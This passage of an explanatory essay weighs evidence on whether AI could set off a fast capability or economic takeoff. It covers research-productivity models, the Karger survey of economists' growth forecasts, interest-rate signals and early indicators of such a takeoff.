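Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the pace of medicine. It shows that AI can produce good ideas, but a shortage of ideas may not be what limits progress in medicine. METR also found no acceleration in optimisation, where answers are easy to check, so easy checking does not guarantee faster progress. METR suggests several possible reasons, including how much people spend on AI in each field, how well the problems suit language models, and how much companies keep secret.

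Slow progress in some fields would limit explosive growth more than in others. In Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, biology and most other sciences are in a category with a weight of 0.54, so slow progress there would hardly change the threshold. Chip research has a weight of 5. Designers can test much of a chip in simulation, but engineers have to make physical chips to learn whether a new manufacturing process works. The forecast depends far more on whether AI can speed up that step than on whether it can prove theorems.

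### Evidence that could decide it

The loss figures are an early test of what caused OpenAI's acceleration. If it came from a backlog, the decline in loss should slow once the company has used up that backlog, probably during 2027. If AI researchers caused it, the faster decline should continue and steepen as better models are used in the research. Rapid growth in computing power could make the two causes hard to tell apart, so companies would need to publish how much they used to train each model.

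Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. Economists could then estimate βS properly and find out which of Whitfill and Wu's two answers is right. A company could learn more by randomly giving some research teams ten times as many AI agents and others ten times as much computing power for experiments, then comparing how much each group improved training efficiency. If the extra agents achieved little without extra computing power, software alone would be unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion.

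In fields other than AI, the best test of whether AI is making research more productive is Bloom and colleagues' measure, with spending on AI counted as research effort. Applying it to chip density, crop yields and new medicines would show whether a dollar of research buys more progress than it did a few years earlier. If AI doubled the number of discoveries while research spending tripled, research productivity would still be falling. Laboratories could also run a randomised trial that gives some groups the best available AI and counts the results that other scientists can reproduce. The trial would take several years, because the experiments would still take as long as they do now.

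## What each view implies for the speed of an AI takeoff

A capability takeoff could begin years before an economic takeoff, or happen without one. AI systems might start to improve very quickly while national output kept growing at its usual pace, because the companies that build AI are a tiny part of the economy. Productivity could also grow quickly without a capability takeoff. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, firms could spend the next decade learning to use what they have.

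### Why AI could speed up first

The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, in a country with about 160 million workers. If AI research accounted for 0.2% of national output and became three times as productive over two years, national output would rise by about 0.4%. That is 0.2 percentage points a year, which is smaller than many revisions to the productivity figures. Statisticians might not record even that much, because they value most of the research that companies do for themselves at cost. A laboratory that makes three times as many discoveries on the same budget therefore has the same measured output as before.

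AI companies can also use a better model to develop the next one straight away, without waiting for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. Their research happens on computers and has many clear measures of success, and they know their own work better than anyone else's.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips for its models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI has reached the level of human experts, that it costs no more to run than it does now, and that OpenAI uses all this capacity for research.

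The rest of the economy could not speed up so abruptly. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people might not speed up technological progress much at first, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

### Is slow productivity growth evidence against a capability takeoff?

People who expect a capability takeoff can reasonably give little weight to weak productivity figures. Even if AI progress sped up tenfold next year, that year's national figures would look much as they do now.

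Productivity figures still matter a little. If today's models were close to replacing AI researchers, they should also be close to replacing many other people who work at computers, and employers would have good reason to buy them. In programming, the nearest comparison, a huge rise in code has led to few extra releases. A capability takeoff also needs money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made about $448 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. That is about 1.5% of American GDP, and investors are unlikely to keep funding this investment if AI's customers gain little.

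A rough calculation shows how far the figures should change someone's mind. Suppose a person puts the chance of a capability takeoff in the next five years at 30%. They think weak productivity growth today is 90% likely if no takeoff is coming and 75% likely if one is. Weak growth should then lower their estimate to about 26%:

(0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.26

Slow productivity growth is therefore weak evidence against a fast capability takeoff, and stronger evidence that an economic takeoff has not already begun.

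### How long a capability takeoff could last

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They measure progress by software quality, which now doubles about every 4.5 months. In the idea production function, they set λ (the response to more researchers) at 1.40 and β (how fast ideas get harder to find) at 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take:

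4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because duplicated effort should keep it at 1 or below. The table shows the results with a λ of 1 and with other changes.

| Assumption | Time until AI progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' estimates | 17 months |
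| λ is 1, with the same ratio of λ to β | 23 months |
| Software quality starts by doubling every 9 months | 34 months |
| Every doubling needs a new three-month training run | Never (at most 1.5 times as fast) |
| β is larger than λ | Never (progress slows down) |

The third row matters because some of the gains credited to software may have come from chips. The fourth matters because training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think companies could partly avoid this limit by improving a finished model repeatedly without retraining it, but they don't know how far that can go. The last row is also possible, because in two of the three areas of AI research with estimates, the plausible range for λ/β includes values below 1.

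Other limits, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, could prolong a takeoff further. The internet may not supply enough new text to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, so AI would have to learn more from its own attempts at tasks. Governments could also limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period, an option that Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider.

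Ord expects any period of accelerating progress to end when companies can no longer use each AI system to shorten the time it takes to build the next.

An economic takeoff would probably take longer, because someone has to build the power plants, robots and factories. Even so, some economic models produce very fast growth well before AI does everything. In a model from Epoch AI, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with cautious investors and workers who are slow to change jobs. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) consider three scenarios for 2030 in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year.

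In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, by contrast, an unlimited free supply of all cognitive work raises GDP by 19% in total, little more than one year's growth in that extreme scenario. The two results cannot both be close to the truth. Both assume that AI can do a great deal, but they differ on what that would do to the economy.

### What the four positions imply

If Gordon is right, even a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities would not raise productivity growth much. AI could prove theorems and write software very quickly and still leave construction, transport and care largely as they are. Output per hour would grow by 1% to 1.5% a year in the 2030s. A productivity boom like that of 1996–2004 would be strong evidence against him, because he expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did.

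If the gains are delayed, growth should pick up as firms finish reorganising. Eric Maskin of Harvard, one of the economists polled by the Kent Clark Center, expects AI to raise growth very substantially but thinks this may take more than ten years. Judging by the computer boom and the postwar decades, output per hour might then grow by about 2.5% to 3.5% a year. A takeoff in AI capabilities could prolong the wait by making firms reorganise repeatedly.

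If weak links are the main limit, the speed of an economic takeoff depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Acemoglu (2024) reasons that AI's effects over the next decade must come mostly from existing technologies and improvements to them, so his low forecast would be too low if much more capable systems arrived and spread within the decade. Jones and Tonetti consider faster progress. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* notes that output is only 4% higher by 2040 on their slow path. On their fast path, growth is nearing 10% a year by then.

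If AI can speed up growth far beyond past rates, a capability takeoff might take a year or two, and an economic takeoff would follow as fast as people and machines could build equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth only about an even chance this century, so slow growth in the 2030s would not prove them wrong, though it would count heavily against people who expect explosive growth by 2040.

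The thresholds in the table are rough, but each is specific enough to be wrong.

| Position | Growth in the 2030s | Length of an economic takeoff | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays slow | 1% to 1.5% a year in output per hour | No takeoff | Output per hour grows by about 3% a year for five years or more while hours also rise |
| The gains are delayed | 2.5% to 3.5% a year in output per hour | About ten years, after a wait of similar length | By the early 2030s, firms that reorganised around AI in the mid-2020s are no more productive than similar firms that did not |
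| Unautomated work keeps the gains small | From a little over 2% a year to nearly 10%, depending on the pace of automation | Several decades, unless machines improve very fast | In industries where people still do essential tasks, output rises almost in line with what AI produces |
| AI speeds growth far beyond past rates | Above 10% a year at some point, perhaps reaching 30% | A few years | AI and robots can do nearly all work as cheaply as people, yet growth stays below 5% for ten years |

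The fast path in the third row overlaps with the fourth, so growth figures alone may not distinguish them. We would also need to know which tasks people still do and whether those tasks are holding back the rest. If AI companies handed nearly all their research to AI and progress did not speed up, that would rule out a capability takeoff much sooner than the national figures could.

### What economists forecast

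Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of both kinds of takeoff from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

The researchers described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots can do the dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

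Respondents then forecast economic growth, both on their actual expectations and on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true.

| Median forecast of GDP growth, % a year | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
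| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. But none of the groups forecast growth close to 30%, even when they assumed rapid AI progress.

### Why the rapid forecast looks low

In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI. A single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts. Robots can clean up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing faster than most people. Karger and colleagues count AI as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Firms could therefore replace most of their workers without paying more, so critics doubt that this would add only about a percentage point to growth.

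Timing explains part of the puzzle. The 3.3% covers growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so nearly all of that growth would happen before that AI existed. The 3.5% for 2045–49 is much harder to explain, because businesses would have had 15 years to use the technology.

The economists' written reasons mostly concern the economy rather than AI. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and political instability to hold growth back, and shortages of chips and energy to limit firms' use of AI. Some noted that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. Others thought rapid progress could lead to war, social unrest or a loss of control over AI, which would reduce output. One argued that growth might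 peak in the early 2040s and slow once every industry had adopted AI, in which case the boom would come before the 2045–49 period the question covered.

The forecast is also less modest than it looks, because fewer people would produce the output. Under rapid progress, economists expect labour force participation to fall from about 62% of adults to 55% by 2050. Their median forecast is that output per hour would grow 4.0% a year in 2045–49, faster than in the computer boom or the postwar decades.

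Economists forecast that by 2050 the economy in the rapid scenario will be 25% larger than in their main forecast. That is close to the 19% gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate for free cognitive work, so the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is plausible if robots do little. In the same model, an unlimited supply of 95% of all tasks makes output 3.6 times as large, which would add about 6.6 points a year to growth over 20 years. For growth to be as low as the economists forecast, rules, customs or slow construction would have to keep most of the scenario's machines out of use.

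Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, describes his answers in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He forecast growth of 32% a year for 2030–50, with a 10% chance of growth above 85%, and he thinks many of the other forecasts are about ten times too low. He thinks most participants assumed that AI would spread through existing companies at the usual pace. He expects AI to start and run new companies, which would not need to retrain anyone and could drive slower rivals out of business. This is a good objection to using electrification as a guide, though new companies would still need land, permits and equipment.

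The way Karger and colleagues ran their survey may also have made the forecasts too cautious. They acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. McCluskey notes that only 30 of roughly 2,200 invited AI industry professionals took part, and suspects that those who saw the largest effects were too busy to respond. Nonetheless, according to the Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the study will probably remain the best set of estimates for some time.

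Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues later found that they disagree more about its economic effects than about its capabilities. McCluskey doubts that anyone can separate the two questions for forecasts more than ten years ahead, because capable AI would change how quickly businesses adopt it.

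### Interest rates as a market forecast

Investors also have views about growth, and they lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates should rise well before AI transforms the economy. (Halperin is also one of the authors of the forecasting study.) People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. In a standard model:

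real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption per person + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, a γ of 1 and no extinction risk, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years.

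Real interest rates have risen since the pandemic, but AI is probably not the main reason. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds went from about −1% at the end of 2021 to around 2% in 2024. Most of that rise came in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and reduced its bond holdings to fight inflation. Heavy government borrowing has also pushed rates up. Spending on data centres may have too, by increasing demand for investment money, but a company can borrow to build a data centre without expecting 30% economic growth.

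Long-term rates are also a blunt measure of small probabilities. Suppose investors think there is a chance p that explosive growth will start well within the next 30 years. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years would be worth very little to them in that case, because they would already be dozens of times richer. The bond's price today therefore falls by about a fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − p) / 30:

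- A 10% chance adds about 0.35 percentage points.
- The 14% chance that economists give to rapid AI progress adds about 0.5 points, if it always led to explosive growth.
- A 50% chance adds about 2.3 points.

A rise of 0.35 points would be easy to confuse with the effects of a budget deficit. Interest rates can therefore show whether most investors think explosive growth is likely, but not whether they think it has a one-in-ten chance. Most investors may also never have considered the question.

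### Signs that would come before productivity

The earliest signs of a capability takeoff would appear inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data on the share of research that AI completes and how fast training efficiency improves. If AI did much more of the research but efficiency improved no faster than before, bottlenecks would be offsetting the gains from automation.

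For an economic takeoff, Karger and colleagues' survey offers some useful benchmarks. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| Indicator | 2024 or 2025 | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American electricity that AI uses | 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Growth of output per hour, five-year average | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

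Electricity use and working hours would change far more than productivity growth, so they would show much sooner which path the economy is on. A recent national survey found that 6.3% of work hours involved AI, well on the way to the level economists expected for 2030. But heavy use of AI does not guarantee productivity gains, so these figures can more easily rule out a takeoff than confirm one.

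Orders for industrial robots, chip-making machines and power equipment should also rise before output does. If weak links are holding growth back, work that only people can do should become steadily more expensive compared with the work AI does. If the price of that work began to fall too, machines would be starting to take over the remaining tasks. Another sign, from McCluskey's forecast, is the number of fast-growing companies with almost no employees. His median date for AI's economy-wide effects becoming obvious is early 2030.
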